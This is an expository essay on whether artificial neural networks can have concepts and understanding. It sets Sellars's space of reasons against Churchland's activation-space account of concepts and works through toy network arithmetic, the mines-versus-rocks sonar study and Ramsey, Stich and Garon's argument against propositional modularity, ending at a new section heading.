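# Can neural networks ground concepts and understanding? Churchland, McDowell and the evidence from machines

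## What the dispute is about, and its source in Wilfrid Sellars

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn a task by adjusting many internal settings, a method loosely based on the way nerve cells strengthen and weaken their connections. People now use them to recognise faces, translate texts and hold conversations. Whether such a network can have concepts, or understand anything, is a question in the philosophy of mind. Two of the most developed positions on it belong to Paul Churchland, a Canadian philosopher who spent most of his career in San Diego, and John McDowell, a South African-born philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh. Churchland holds that a concept is a region in a space of neural activation, and that thinking is the transformation of one pattern of activation into another. McDowell holds that a state has conceptual content only as the exercise of a capacity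 to respond to reasons, and that a description of causal mechanisms leaves this capacity out. Neither man seems to have answered the other in print, but both built on the work of the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989), and much of their disagreement comes from keeping different parts of it.

Suppose an engineer trains a network on several thousand photographs until it sorts new ones into "cat" and "not cat" with hardly a mistake. A four-year-old looks at one of the photographs and says, "That is a cat because it has whiskers." The network may well sort photographs better than the child, but she also gives a reason for her verdict. If somebody shows her a seal, which has whiskers too, she can see that her reason was a poor one and look for a better one. She can also infer from her verdict that the cat is an animal, was once a kitten, and will probably dislike a bath.

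Whiskers may influence the network too, if the pixels that show them push its output towards "cat". An engineer could confirm this by painting them out. In that case the whiskers are part of the cause of the output, but the question remains whether they are also a reason for the network. On one view, the child just has more of what the network has, with more categories, more connections between them, and the ability to speak. On another, treating something as a reason is a different kind of ability, which no amount of additional sorting would produce. The child's words alone can't settle the question, because a language model (a network trained to predict text) will write the same sentence on request.

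### The terms

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something, as a belief can be about the weather. The word has no special connection with doing things on purpose. Morgan and Piccinini (2017), in *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, trace the modern discussion to the German philosopher Franz Brentano, who held in 1874 that this property distinguishes mental states from everything else. They explain that it is puzzling because ordinary physical relations hold between things that exist, whereas a person can think about a fairy. Yet what a state is about seems to affect what people do. For example, a woman's desire to meet Elvis explains her trip to Graceland, even though Elvis is dead.

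Content is what a state or sentence represents, and it allows the state or sentence to be correct or incorrect. Morgan and Piccinini explain content through conditions of satisfaction. The belief that Elvis is dead is true if he is dead, and the desire to drink a martini is fulfilled if the person drinks one. Only the belief can be criticized as incorrect for failing to fit the world, because a desire requires the world to fit it. States like these are called propositional attitudes, and we specify them with a that-clause, as in "she believes that it is raining" or "he hopes that it will stop."

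"Concept" is harder to define without taking sides. A concept is at least something that recurs across attitudes. For example, a child who believes that this is a cat, hopes that the cat will stay and doubts that cats can swim is using the concept *cat* in all three attitudes. Some philosophers would grant this concept to anything that reliably tells cats from other things. Others also require that its possessor can use it in judgements and knows something of what follows from them. Understanding is also hard to define neutrally. To understand a word or a claim is to be able to apply it to new cases, draw consequences from it, and know what would count for and against it. Few people would object to that rough description, but they disagree over what has to be true of a creature or a machine for it to fit.

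### How a layered network works

A layered network is made up of units that each hold one number, an activation level, which in the simplest designs lies between 0 and 1. Each unit in the first layer holds the brightness of one pixel in the picture. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, a positive or negative setting on the connection, and adds up the products. It then converts the total *x* to a number between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function, commonly 1/(1 + e^−x). Further layers do the same, and the final layer gives the answer.

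At any moment the activation levels of one layer form a list, its activation vector. If we draw a space with one dimension for each unit of the layer, the vector becomes a point in that space, the activation space. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose that a picture of a cat produces the levels (0.9, 0.1) in a two-unit middle layer, a picture of a dog (0.8, 0.2), and a picture of a car (0.1, 0.9). The distance between two points follows from Pythagoras:

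- cat to dog: √((0.9 − 0.8)² + (0.1 − 0.2)²) = √0.02 ≈ 0.14
- cat to car: √((0.9 − 0.1)² + (0.1 − 0.9)²) = √1.28 ≈ 1.13

The cat lies about eight times as far from the car as from the dog, and the rest of the network can use this. An output unit that should be high for animals and low for everything else could have a weight of 2 on its connection from the first middle unit and −2 on its connection from the second. For the cat, its total is 2 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.6, which the S-shaped function turns into 0.83. The dog gets 0.77 and the car 0.17. Such a network generalises largely because new cases land near old ones. A photograph of an unfamiliar animal that lands between the cat and the dog, at (0.85, 0.15), gets 0.80, although the network was never trained on that animal.

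The weights come from training by error correction. The network starts with random weights, so its early answers are useless. The engineer supplies a picture and the right answer, which the training program compares with the network's output. In the example, the right answer for the cat is 1 and the output is 0.83, so the error is 0.17. The program then changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the activation that came along that connection. With a step size of 0.5, the weight of 2 rises to 2.08 and the weight of −2 rises to −1.99, and the same picture would now give 0.84. For weights further back, a procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each one contributed to the final error and corrects it to match. The program repeats this over many pictures.

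Training sets the position of cats in the middle layer as a by-product of getting the answers right, so the position depends on which answers the engineer asked for. Cat and dog lie close together partly because the task doesn't require the network to distinguish them. If the engineer had trained it to tell cats from dogs, error correction would have tended to push the two points apart. We know that the pair of numbers (0.9, 0.1) goes with cats because we know which picture went in, since nothing in the numbers themselves refers to cats.

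### The Given and the space of reasons

Sellars's best-known work, *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, which he first gave as lectures in London in March 1956, bears on devices of this sort more directly than its date suggests. In it he attacked what he called the Myth of the Given. In its general form, the myth is the error of supposing that something without conceptual content can justify a belief. It is attractive because if every belief gets its support from another belief, the whole structure seems to have nothing holding it up. Philosophers therefore looked for a bottom layer that supports the rest and needs no support itself, and many of them found it in bare sensation.

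Sellars showed that the philosophers who took this view, the sense-datum theorists, held three claims that cannot all be true. They held that to sense a red patch is already to know that the patch is red. They held that no one has to learn to sense, since a newborn baby does it. And as empiricists, they held that knowing a fact about something means classifying it, which people have to learn to do. The simplest way to remove the inconsistency is to deny that sensing is knowing. Sensations may then still cause beliefs and be necessary for perception, but they are no longer evidence.

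A natural proposal is that the remark "This is green" expresses knowledge when it is reliable, meaning that the speaker tends to make it when, and only when, a green thing is in front of her in good light. Sellars called this the "thermometer view", a nickname he took from the Oxford philosopher H. H. Price. He accepted part of it. He thought a report needs authority, and on this view it can have authority only because other people can infer from her making it that something green is present. But he also required the speaker herself to recognise that authority, and he considered this requirement decisive. She must know that such remarks are reliable signs of green things in standard conditions, so she needs the concept of such a remark and some concept of standard conditions. It follows that nobody can know even one fact by observation without knowing many other things.

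The cat-sorting network easily passes the test of reliability, and an engineer can infer a cat from its output as one infers a temperature from a column of mercury. But nothing in the arithmetic of the previous pages amounts to the network recognising that its output reliably indicates a cat. Even a piece of iron responds reliably to water, by rusting, as deVries (2011) points out in *Sellars vs. McDowell on the Structure of Sensory Consciousness*. He uses the example to argue that responding reliably is not enough for sentience, but it works equally well against the idea that responding reliably is enough for having a concept of water.

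Sellars's requirement faces an obvious objection. If observing that something is green presupposes knowing that one's reports are reliable, and one can only have learned this from earlier observations, it seems that nobody could ever have started observing. Sellars replied that the earlier episodes did not have to be knowledge at the time. An adult can now remember that he used to say "green" when green things were around, and treat this as evidence that his reports are reliable, even though his infant utterances were only habits. In the work's most famous sentence, which underlies this reply, Sellars wrote that calling a state one of knowing is "placing it in the logical space of reasons", the space of justifying what one says and being able to justify it. He contrasted this with describing the state empirically.

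The reply stops the regress, but it doesn't explain much about how habits turn into knowledge. The child's first words were trained responses too, so this step seems to be where she and the network differ.

*Sellars and the Space of Reasons* (McDowell 2018) argues that Sellars's space of reasons includes all thought and experience with conceptual content, not just knowledge. Sellars speaks of the "epistemic character" of thinking of a celestial city, which is not a case of knowing anything, and he equates that character with intentionality. So a person already has a position in the space of reasons when something merely looks red to her or when she thinks of a city in the sky. The textual evidence for this reading is good. It implies that a network outside the space would lack conceptual content altogether, whereas if the space covered only knowledge, the network could still have concepts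 and thoughts. McDowell also thinks that Sellars chose his words badly when he opposed the space of reasons to empirical description, since it is a fact about a person that she knows something, and people often find it out by experience.

Sellars's account of meaning supports the same conclusion. He proposed that "The German word *rot* means red" conveys that *rot* plays the role in German that "red" plays in English. He did not think it reports a link between a word and a colour, as "Cowley adjoins Oxford" reports a relation between two places, because "*Und* means and" has the same form and there is no object called Conjunction for *und* to be linked to. He granted that *rot* could not mean red unless German speakers associated it with red things, but this association is only part of the word's role, which also includes the inferences in which the word takes part. The output label "cat"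 in the sorting network has the association but hardly any of the rest of the role.

### The two images

Sellars's later essay *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* (1962) complicates the impression that he opposed any attempt to find concepts in a mechanism. It describes two complete pictures of human beings in the world, which philosophers have to fuse into one, as two eyes give a single view in depth. The manifest image is the framework in which people first became aware of themselves as people. It has room for careful observation and statistics, and leaves out only the reasoning that explains what we perceive by postulating things we cannot perceive. The scientific image results from that reasoning, and in it a human being is a complex physical system.

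Wilfrid Sellars held that thoughts could turn out to be processes in the brain, because our ordinary concept of a thought leaves open what thoughts are made of. We conceive of thoughts on the model of speech, as inner episodes that relate to one another and to their circumstances roughly as sentences do. Sellars compared this to following a foreign chess match by telegraph. The reader of the telegrams knows only that some items play the roles of king and pawn, and doesn't need to know what they look like or what they are made of. Sellars mentioned computers as a further step in the same analogy. He found sensation much more troublesome than thought, because every part of an expanse of colour is itself an expanse of colour, whereas a group of nerve cells is ultimately made up of single cells.

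This strongly favours Churchland's side. Yet in the same essay Sellars wrote that a thinker must be able to hold his own thoughts up to standards and ask whether they are correct, relevant and supported by evidence. He denied that the concept of a person who is subject to standards could be rebuilt from the concepts of physics. He called this impossibility a matter of strict logic, although he admitted that he was offering only clues to the proof. Instead of seeking a translation, he argued that to regard something as a person is to count it as a fellow member of a community whose members share intentions of the form "we shall do such-and-such". Sharing an intention is a different activity from describing, so the language of persons should be added to the scientific image and does not compete with it.

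Valencia (2025), in *Reason, Nature, and the Image of Man-in-the-World*, summarizes the resulting position as normative irreducibility combined with causal reducibility. No statement about neurons means the same as a statement about what someone ought to conclude, yet there is nothing in a person's makeup beyond what science describes. This position may not be stable. If normative standards are essential to thinking, it is not obvious that a causal account that omits them captures thinking at all, but if it does, it is unclear what the standards add.

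### Signifying and picturing

Sellars also had a more specific way to hold the two sides together, which was to distinguish two relations between mind and world, signifying and picturing. Sachs, in *A cybernetic theory of persons*, traces the distinction to Sellars's essay "Being and Being Known". When we say that a word means something, we are talking about what it signifies, which depends on its role in a practice that has rules. Picturing is a natural correspondence between one set of things or events and another, something like the correspondence between the groove of a gramophone record and the music, and it holds whether or not anyone has a rule about it. The child's word "cat" signifies through its place in her language. It also pictures, because the noises her nervous system produces, along with the brain events behind them, vary in a complicated but regular way with the comings and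 goings of cats.

If meaning were only a role in a practice of giving reasons, the practice might go on without any connection to anything outside it. Picturing is supposed to provide that connection. Valencia describes picturing as the order of causal and representational structures that makes the order of meaning and justification possible.

The toy activation space looks like a simple candidate for a picture in this sense, since the distances between its points match, very roughly, how alike the animals and cars are. Sellars's readers disagree about how far his notion extends. Some confine picturing to simple factual utterances and the episodes behind them, while others take it as a theory of how any animal represents its surroundings. Sachs explains picturing in terms of feedback cycles of the kind the mathematician Norbert Wiener studied in machines, which would mean that quite simple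 devices could picture things.

This mixed inheritance produced two schools, which philosophers call "right" and "left" Sellarsian. The names come from the right and left followers of Hegel, not from politics. Right Sellarsians put the scientific image first and look to picturing for an account of how minds represent. They include Paul and Patricia Churchland, Daniel Dennett and Ruth Millikan. *Prospects for a Stereoscopic Vision of our Thinking Nature* reports that Millikan regards her own work as pursuing the picturing theme. Left Sellarsians, of whom Richard Rorty, Robert Brandom and McDowell are the best known, put the space of reasons and the attack on the Given first.

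Each side has also rejected part of Sellars's view. Sellars suggested that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires works like a theory, with thoughts as its unobserved entities. Morgan and Piccinini note that he took the theory's success as a strong reason to believe it. Churchland accepted that this talk works like a theory but concluded that the theory is false and that a mature neuroscience will drop its beliefs and desires, a position called eliminative materialism. McDowell rejects picturing. According to deVries, he regards Sellars's sensations as "idle wheels" that don't help explain how thought bears on the world. He also does not accept that the scientific image covers all of nature, which in Valencia's account includes the "second nature" that people acquire through upbringing.

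The labels therefore mark a difference of emphasis more reliably than two clear doctrines, and Sellars himself fits neither. His own test for machines would presumably have had two parts. The first concerns picturing, and a network might pass it. The second concerns membership of a community that holds its members to standards. Sellars was more open about who could belong than his insistence on language might suggest, and wrote that we could recognise a dolphin or a Martian as a person, provided we could think of ourselves and it as belonging to one community.

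## Churchland's replacement of beliefs by activation patterns, 1979–1990

Churchland began his case against our everyday theory of beliefs and desires in *Scientific Realism and the Plasticity of Mind* (1979). The best-known version of the case, *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), calls the everyday explanation of behaviour by beliefs, desires and other propositional attitudes "folk psychology". At that time he had almost nothing to replace it with. The artificial networks of the later 1980s gave him a candidate, and by 1989 he was describing concepts, explanations and whole scientific theories as features of a space of activation.

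### The argument of 1981

The argument runs as follows:

1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory, so it could turn out to be false.
2. It explains little or nothing about sleep, learning, memory, mental illness and much else that goes on in minds.
3. It has hardly developed since the ancient Greeks.
4. Its categories have no visible connection with those of biology and neuroscience, which also explain behaviour.
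5. Beliefs and desires may therefore not exist, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off.

Churchland thought folk psychology was "quite probably" false, but he wrote that the evidence only made it a serious candidate for elimination, and that nobody could yet insist on a stronger conclusion.

His case for calling folk psychology a theory starts from the form of ordinary explanations. If a man takes an umbrella, we might say that he wanted to stay dry and believed that the umbrella would help. This explains his action only if people who want something, and believe that they can bring it about by some action, generally do the action unless they have a conflicting desire. Churchland called such generalisations laws and compared them with the laws of physics. "Has a mass of *m* kilograms" has a slot for a number, and "believes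 that *p*" has a slot for a proposition. A physical law uses the arithmetical relations between the numbers:

- If *x* has mass *m* and a net force *f* acts on it, *x* accelerates at *f*/*m*.

A law of folk psychology uses the logical relations between the propositions:

- If *x* believes that *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, then *x* believes that *q*, barring confusion or distraction.

On this view, "belief" gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs, as "mass" does. Intentionality, which Brentano thought separated the mental from everything else, becomes a feature of how one theory labels its states. The view also offers an answer to how we know that other people have minds. We adopt the hypothesis that they do because it explains their behaviour. Introspection doesn't guarantee that we have beliefs either. Churchland compares our certainty that we do with that of people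 who thought they could see the starry sphere turning round the earth every day.

One objection is that most people have never stated any of these laws and would struggle to do so. Churchland thought that we know them tacitly, which is reasonable, since people also speak grammatically without being able to state the grammar. Simulation theory, which developed later in the 1980s, is a more serious alternative. Its supporters suggest that we predict other people by imagining ourselves in their position and seeing what we would decide. If I predict my sister's reaction to bad news this way, I am using my own mind as a model and may not need a theory of minds at all. This weakens Churchland's account of how we make the prediction, but it doesn't entirely protect beliefs, because when I conclude that she believes the news, my claim about her could still be false.

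### Explanatory failure and stagnation

Churchland's list of what folk psychology fails to explain also includes creative imagination, differences in intelligence, visual illusions, and the ability to catch a ball on the run. An obvious objection is that nobody ever used beliefs and desires to explain these things. They are good for explaining why someone went to the station, and a theory isn't false because it doesn't explain other things.

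Learning is a better example for Churchland, because folk psychology does offer an account of it, as the acquisition of beliefs. But infants and animals learn a great deal without language, and a child has to learn how to form and handle complicated beliefs. Churchland concluded that a theory that describes all learning as the storage of propositional attitudes cannot explain how that skill arises. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that thought has a language-like form from birth would save the folk account, but it requires a lot of innate structure. Churchland also saw no reason to model the thinking of all animals on language, which only one species has.

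The charge of stagnation is harder to assess. According to Churchland, we are hardly better than Sophocles at explaining behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, and the theory's scope has shrunk. People once explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury, but now apply such terms literally only to humans and the higher animals. One could equally see this narrowing as progress, since people found out where the theory works.

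Psychologists had also built on folk psychology. In the 1960s and 1970s they developed models of memory that store each fact as a separate item in a web of labelled links, and used them to predict how quickly and accurately people answer questions. These models took over the folk idea that memories have propositional content and can be gained or lost. Churchland's description is unfair to this research, though it may fit everyday talk.

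Another objection is that folk psychology predicts well. If a colleague says that she will be at the station at six, she will probably be there, and in 1981 no examination of her neurons could have told anyone so. Churchland called the average person's success at such predictions "remarkable", but he replied that a practice can succeed for reasons other than the truth of the theory attached to it. Alchemists had some control over metals, but it came mostly from the craft they had learned as apprentices, and their theory of spirits followed the craft. Success is therefore weak evidence for a theory when people can describe the successful practice without it. People can describe an alchemist's recipe without mentioning spirits, but it is much less clear how they could describe the prediction about the colleague without mentioning what she meant or intended, so this objection seems to me to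 keep most of its force.

### Alchemy and the retreat to function

Churchland thought folk psychology's worst failing was its isolation from the other sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience fit together into one account of how human beings came about and how their bodies work. Beliefs and desires have no place in that account, and he saw no prospect of reducing them to anything in it.

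The standard defence came from functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of what it is made of. Pain, for example, would be the state that injury causes and that makes a creature cry out and pull away. Nerve cells could play such a role, and perhaps silicon chips could too, so we shouldn't expect beliefs to correspond to anything in neuroscience. Sellars's chess match by telegraph supports a similar view.

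Churchland answers with an imaginary defence of alchemy. In one version of alchemy, four spirits gave substances their properties, and the spirit called mercury made metals shiny and easy to melt. When modern chemistry arrived, an alchemist could have said that "ensouled by mercury" names a functional state, which a substance is in if it tends to reflect light, melt when heated and combine with certain other substances. Many different arrangements of atoms could fit that description, so the alchemist would conclude that chemistry had not refuted his theory.

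The example shows that anyone can rescue a bad theory in this way, so the functionalist defence is not enough to show that folk psychology is a good theory. It does not show that folk psychology is as bad as alchemy. In Sellars's analogy, the telegrams report an actual game, but it is in dispute whether anything in the head plays the roles that folk psychology assigns. Churchland also acknowledged that a correct theory of cognition might be functional, but he expected its roles to look very different from those of belief and desire. He also replied briefly to the charge that reasons are norms and so cannot be reduced to causes.

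Even if the theory about beliefs is false, there is a separate difficulty in concluding that beliefs do not exist, because scientists often replace a theory but keep the things it was about. Astronomers before Copernicus were wrong about how the planets move, but the planets existed. *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (1990), by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski and Patricia Churchland, Paul's wife, who shares his general outlook, gives the example of light, which did not disappear when physicists explained optics by electromagnetic radiation. Beliefs could be like light or the planets and unlike phlogiston. Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski say that only further research can decide whether scientists should revise a category or reject it.

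There is no agreed test for telling these cases apart. We have to look at the new theory and ask whether it contains anything similar enough to the old entities to count as them. In 1981 there was no new theory of cognition, so Churchland couldn't show that beliefs had no counterpart in one.

### From sentences to points in a space

Churchland did speculate in the paper about what a replacement might look like, though he admitted that the speculation was short on substance. In one scenario, the brain's states are solid shapes in a space of four or five dimensions, and scientists discover the laws by which the shapes change. A sincerely asserted sentence is then like a shadow of one of these shapes. It carries some of the information in the brain state but leaves out most of it.

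Churchland also imagines engineers linking separate brains through an artificial cable like the one that connects the two halves of the brain. The natural cable has about 200 million nerve fibres. Even at one yes-or-no signal per fibre per second, it could carry 200 million bits a second, compared with fewer than 500 for spoken English. People whose brains were linked this way might stop using sentences altogether.

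Work on artificial networks made the picture of states as positions in a space much more definite. *Parallel Distributed Processing*, published in two volumes in 1986, made networks of simple units a serious rival to theories of the mind based on symbols and rules. The approach became known as connectionism. In the same year, Churchland published an account of how layers of nerve cells could convert an object's coordinates in the visual system into coordinates for a movement. On this account, catching a ball requires the brain to turn one list of numbers into another. A network can do this by multiplying and adding, and no belief about the ball's speed is needed.

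One of his main examples was a network that Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski described in 1988. It had to distinguish the sonar echoes of undersea mines from those of rocks, with a metal cylinder standing in for the mine. *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, a description of the data that Scott Fahlman maintained, lists 111 echoes from the cylinder and 97 from rocks, recorded from many angles. Each echo consisted of 60 numbers between 0 and 1, each giving the energy in one frequency band over a certain period, so the network had 60 input units. It had two output units, one for "cylinder" and one for "rock", and a layer of hidden units between the inputs and outputs. The researchers trained it by error correction, running through the training echoes 300 times.

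To find out whether a network has learned anything general, one has to test it on examples that it did not meet in training. Gorman and Sejnowski first divided the 208 echoes at random into 13 groups of 16, trained the network on twelve groups and tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. The results varied a lot between groups, probably because some test echoes came from angles that were rare in the training set. They then made a balanced division into 104 training and 104 test echoes, with a similar range of angles in both. *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks* reports these averages:

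| Hidden units | Correct on new echoes, random division | Correct on new echoes, balanced division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 81.9% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 82.0% | 87.6% |
| 6 | 83.5% | 89.3% |
| 12 | 84.7% | 90.4% |
| 24 | 84.5% | 89.2% |

Adding the first two hidden units produced most of the improvement, and adding more than twelve did not help. With twelve, the network classified 99.8% of its training echoes correctly in both experiments, so part of what it learned applied only to those echoes. Three trained people scored between 88% and 97%, although they may have heard details in the raw signal that the 60 numbers left out. A much simpler method, which gives a new echo the label of the most similar old one, got 82.7% right. The network did better, but the margin was too small to suggest that it worked in some mysterious way.

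Churchland was interested in the hidden layer. If it has twelve units, each echo's activation pattern is a point in a twelve-dimensional space. Before training, the points for mines and rocks are mixed together. Training gradually separates them until most mine echoes fall in one region and most rock echoes in another. Within each region, the most typical examples fall in a smaller area that Churchland called the prototype. He took the word from psychologists, who had found that people think of categories in terms of typical members, so that a robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does.

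In the two-unit layer from the cat example, the output unit has weights of 2 and −2, so its total is 2*a* − 2*b* for a picture that produces the levels (*a*, *b*). Wherever *a* equals *b*, the total is zero and the output is exactly one half. The boundary is therefore a diagonal line, with (0.9, 0.1) for the cat on one side and (0.1, 0.9) for the car on the other. The output moves from one half toward 1 or 0 as a point gets farther from the line. In twelve dimensions, the same arithmetic gives a flat boundary with eleven dimensions.

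### Recognition, inference and theories

In *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), a collection of his papers, Churchland used this picture to redescribe most of what philosophers had discussed in terms of beliefs. On his account, having the concept of a mine means having an activation space with a region for mines, and recognising something as a mine means that the echo produces a point in that region, at or near the prototype.

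Churchland also explained understanding as the activation of a prototype. When a driver sees steam coming from under the bonnet and realises that the engine has overheated, she activates a prototype that carries much more information than the steam does, including the likely cause, what will happen if she drives on, and what usually helps. According to Churchland, she understands the situation because she takes it to be an instance of a general type about which she already has detailed information. Explanations by causes, purposes and laws would then differ in the kind of prototype they activate and would not need separate theories.

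Inference becomes the completion of a vector. Part of a rat is visible behind a box, so the input to the network is incomplete, but the hidden layer still settles near the pattern for a whole rat. Here is a simple case of how this can happen. Let a hidden unit receive a signal of 1 for each of five features, with a weight of 1.5 on each connection, and let it add a fixed number, called a bias, of −3. The S-shaped function then gives the following:

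- With all five features: 5 × 1.5 − 3 = 4.5, which gives 0.99.
- With four features: 4 × 1.5 − 3 = 3, which gives 0.95.
- With three features: 3 × 1.5 − 3 = 1.5, which gives 0.82.

When the unit loses a fifth of its evidence, its activation hardly changes, because its activation curve is nearly flat at the top. Later layers receive almost the same pattern and respond as if the whole animal were there. The network therefore gets from the features it detects to those that usually accompany them without using a premise or a rule.

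This works well for perception and many quick everyday guesses, but less well for arguments. Someone who knows that an object is either a mine or a rock, and learns that it is not a rock, can conclude that it is a mine even if it is nothing like a typical mine. Her conclusion follows from the form of what she knows. Churchland had already called language use "extremely peripheral" to cognition, a late skill of a brain that evolved for other purposes, and he could say the same about formal argument. But he would still have to explain even a peripheral skill, and the child uses this one when she gives whiskers as her reason.

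In *Brainwork* (1993), a review of Churchland's book, the philosopher Robert McCauley lists several points in favour of the approach. A network that is damaged or given poor input usually performs somewhat worse but does not fail completely, much like an ageing brain. It recalls things quickly because it doesn't have to search through a list. Since it contains no sentences, the same kind of account can cover adults, infants and animals, a breadth Churchland had found missing in folk psychology.

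Churchland described a whole theory, such as Newton's mechanics, both as a way of dividing up a person's activation space and as the setting of the connection weights that produces the division. These descriptions are not equivalent. Two people who grew up in different places will have very different weights, so if a theory were a weight setting, no two physicists could hold the same theory. They could share one if it were a division of the space, but two networks that divide their spaces in almost the same way can still learn differently from a new example, so the divisions alone do not explain how somebody changes her mind.

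McCauley noticed the tension. He quotes Churchland's statement that knowing the weights is what lets us predict how concepts will change, and then a later passage where Churchland writes that people behave alike "because their activation spaces are similarly partitioned". The second passage helps those who want to keep the notion of belief, as the dispute over a much smaller network shows.

### A network that stores facts

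Churchland's examples made it plausible that networks can do without beliefs, but did not show that networks have none. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) tried to show that one class of networks has none. They began with the claim that folk psychology requires a belief to have content, to be a separate item that a person can gain or lose more or less by itself, and to be able to cause other beliefs and actions. They called this combination propositional modularity.

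Their example of separateness is Inspector Clouseau, the detective from the comic films. The butler says that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief would lead him to infer that the butler is lying. According to folk psychology, there is a fact about which belief he used. He may have believed for weeks that the hotel was closed without using that belief in this inference.

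The three philosophers then trained a small network, Network A, to judge sixteen sentences. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills", and six were false, such as "Cats have fins". They coded each subject and each predicate as eight binary digits, so "Dogs have fur" entered the network as 11000011 00001111. The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answer for two sentences that were not used in training, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales". It had probably learned that what holds for dogs tends to hold for cats, because both animals had fur, paws and fleas in the training sentences.

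Network A stores the information that dogs have fur, but no part of it stores only this. It has 64 connections from the inputs to the hidden units and 4 from the hidden units to the output. Each sentence sends activation through many of these connections, and each connection's weight helps with many sentences. In the older models of memory, a researcher can delete the node for one fact without affecting the others, but changing Network A's weights to remove one fact would disturb other facts too. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored fact about dogs played a part in the answer about fish. Representation is called distributed when each item involves many units or weights and each of those takes part in many items.

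Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a second network, Network B, in the same way but with one more true sentence, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from those of Network A in many places, and no identifiable part of the difference corresponded to the added fact. Any number of other networks could store "Dogs have fur", and they argued that these networks would have nothing in common that connectionist theory could describe. Folk psychology, by contrast, treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as alike in a way that supports general laws.

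Ramsey and colleagues argued that if networks of this sort turn out to be the right account of human memory, then there are no beliefs. The condition is fairly demanding. Information must be distributed through the network, individual hidden units must have no natural reading as symbols, and the network must be a theory of thinking itself. If it only describes the machinery that runs some other, belief-like process, the argument does not rule out beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues took no position on whether the condition holds. They remarked that people who find it absurd to deny beliefs could use the argument against connectionism instead.

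Some evidence also counted against the condition. A person told once that the car keys are in the refrigerator will remember it without any noticeable effect on the rest of what he knows, whereas Network A would have needed retraining to learn a new fact.

### Beliefs at a higher level of description

Most critics accepted the description of the network but looked for beliefs somewhere other than in its individual weights. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, making the sentence hard to find by inspecting the memory, but the user can still delete it as a separate item. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone found a hidden code of this kind in a network, but said it was up to the critics to find one.

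A more specific proposal was to identify a belief with the activation pattern in the hidden layer. In Network A, "Dogs have fur" produces activation levels of 0.21, 0.75, 0.73 and 0.12, which together define one point in a four-dimensional space. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a layer has only one activation pattern at a time and loses it when the next input arrives. The critics then suggested that a lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern, just as sugar is soluble even when it is dry. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that such dispositions last but denied that they can act separately. All of them depend on the same weights, so nothing makes it true that Clouseau used his belief about the train and not his belief about the hotel.

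This last reply works for Network A. But Network A answers each question in a single pass and never draws one conclusion from another, so one stored fact can never be at work while another is idle. In a network that reached its answers through several intermediate patterns, a pattern for the train might occur when a pattern for the hotel did not. The example therefore does not show that distributed networks in general lack separately active beliefs. Folk psychology may also be less strict than the argument assumes. People often cannot say which of two good reasons moved them, and they don't usually conclude that they had no beliefs.

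Churchland himself also supplied a reason to doubt that networks with the same information have nothing in common. If people behave alike because they divide their activation spaces alike, then their networks share those divisions, however much the weights differ. McCauley infers that explanations of behaviour usually belong at the level of these divisions. Beliefs could then survive as light did, as something real that a more basic theory explains. But the regions of an activation space are most like concepts. A region for dogs and a region for furry things do not yet amount to the belief that dogs have fur, so anyone who wants to find beliefs in a network still has to explain how it combines the two. By 1989, in McCauley's judgement, Churchland had relaxed his eliminativism in several places, although he remained unsympathetic to folk psychology.

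### The charge of self-refutation

Many philosophers thought they could dismiss eliminative materialism without looking at any neural networks. They argued that Churchland's statement of his thesis means something only because it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate it. If the thesis is true, he has no beliefs or intentions, so his words are meaningless and cannot be true. They concluded that the thesis is self-refuting.

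Churchland replied that the argument assumes a theory on which words get their meaning from beliefs. He rejects that theory too, so his critics cannot use it against him without first defending it. He illustrated the mistake with a parallel he credited to Patricia Churchland. Vitalists held that living things differ from dead ones by containing a vital spirit. A seventeenth-century vitalist could tell someone who denied that vital spirit exists that, if the denial were true, the speaker would be dead and his words would be meaningless. This argument fails because the speaker also denies that one needs a vital spirit to be alive.

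Later critics put the charge in terms of truth. McCauley reports that Lynne Rudder Baker and Hilary Putnam argued that without beliefs and intentions there would be nothing left for the word "true" to apply to, so Churchland could not claim truth for his own view. Churchland repeated his point about meaning and added that cognition may aim primarily at ever finer control of the organism's behaviour rather than at truth, and that a better theory might give us standards more demanding than truth. This reply is consistent, but it makes it harder to say in what sense we should accept his theory over folk psychology, which already controls a good deal of behaviour.

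The vitalism parallel answers the charge of contradiction. A person can deny that beliefs exist without presupposing that they do, provided that something else can give his words meaning. The parallel is less helpful in identifying what that is. Biologists eventually replaced vital spirit with an account of metabolism and reproduction, and could explain in detail what keeps the speaker alive. Churchland needs a similar account of what makes a statement be about one thing rather than another, and of what makes it correct or incorrect. He hoped to find it in the positions of points in activation space, but Fodor and Ernest Lepore later objected that such positions cannot supply content.

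## Whether points in an activation space have content, 1988–2012

If concepts are regions in an activation space, those regions must be able to combine into thoughts, and they must be about something. Jerry Fodor argued for more than a decade that they meet neither requirement. He developed the objection about combination with the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn and the one about content with the philosopher Ernest Lepore.

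### Thoughts with recurring parts

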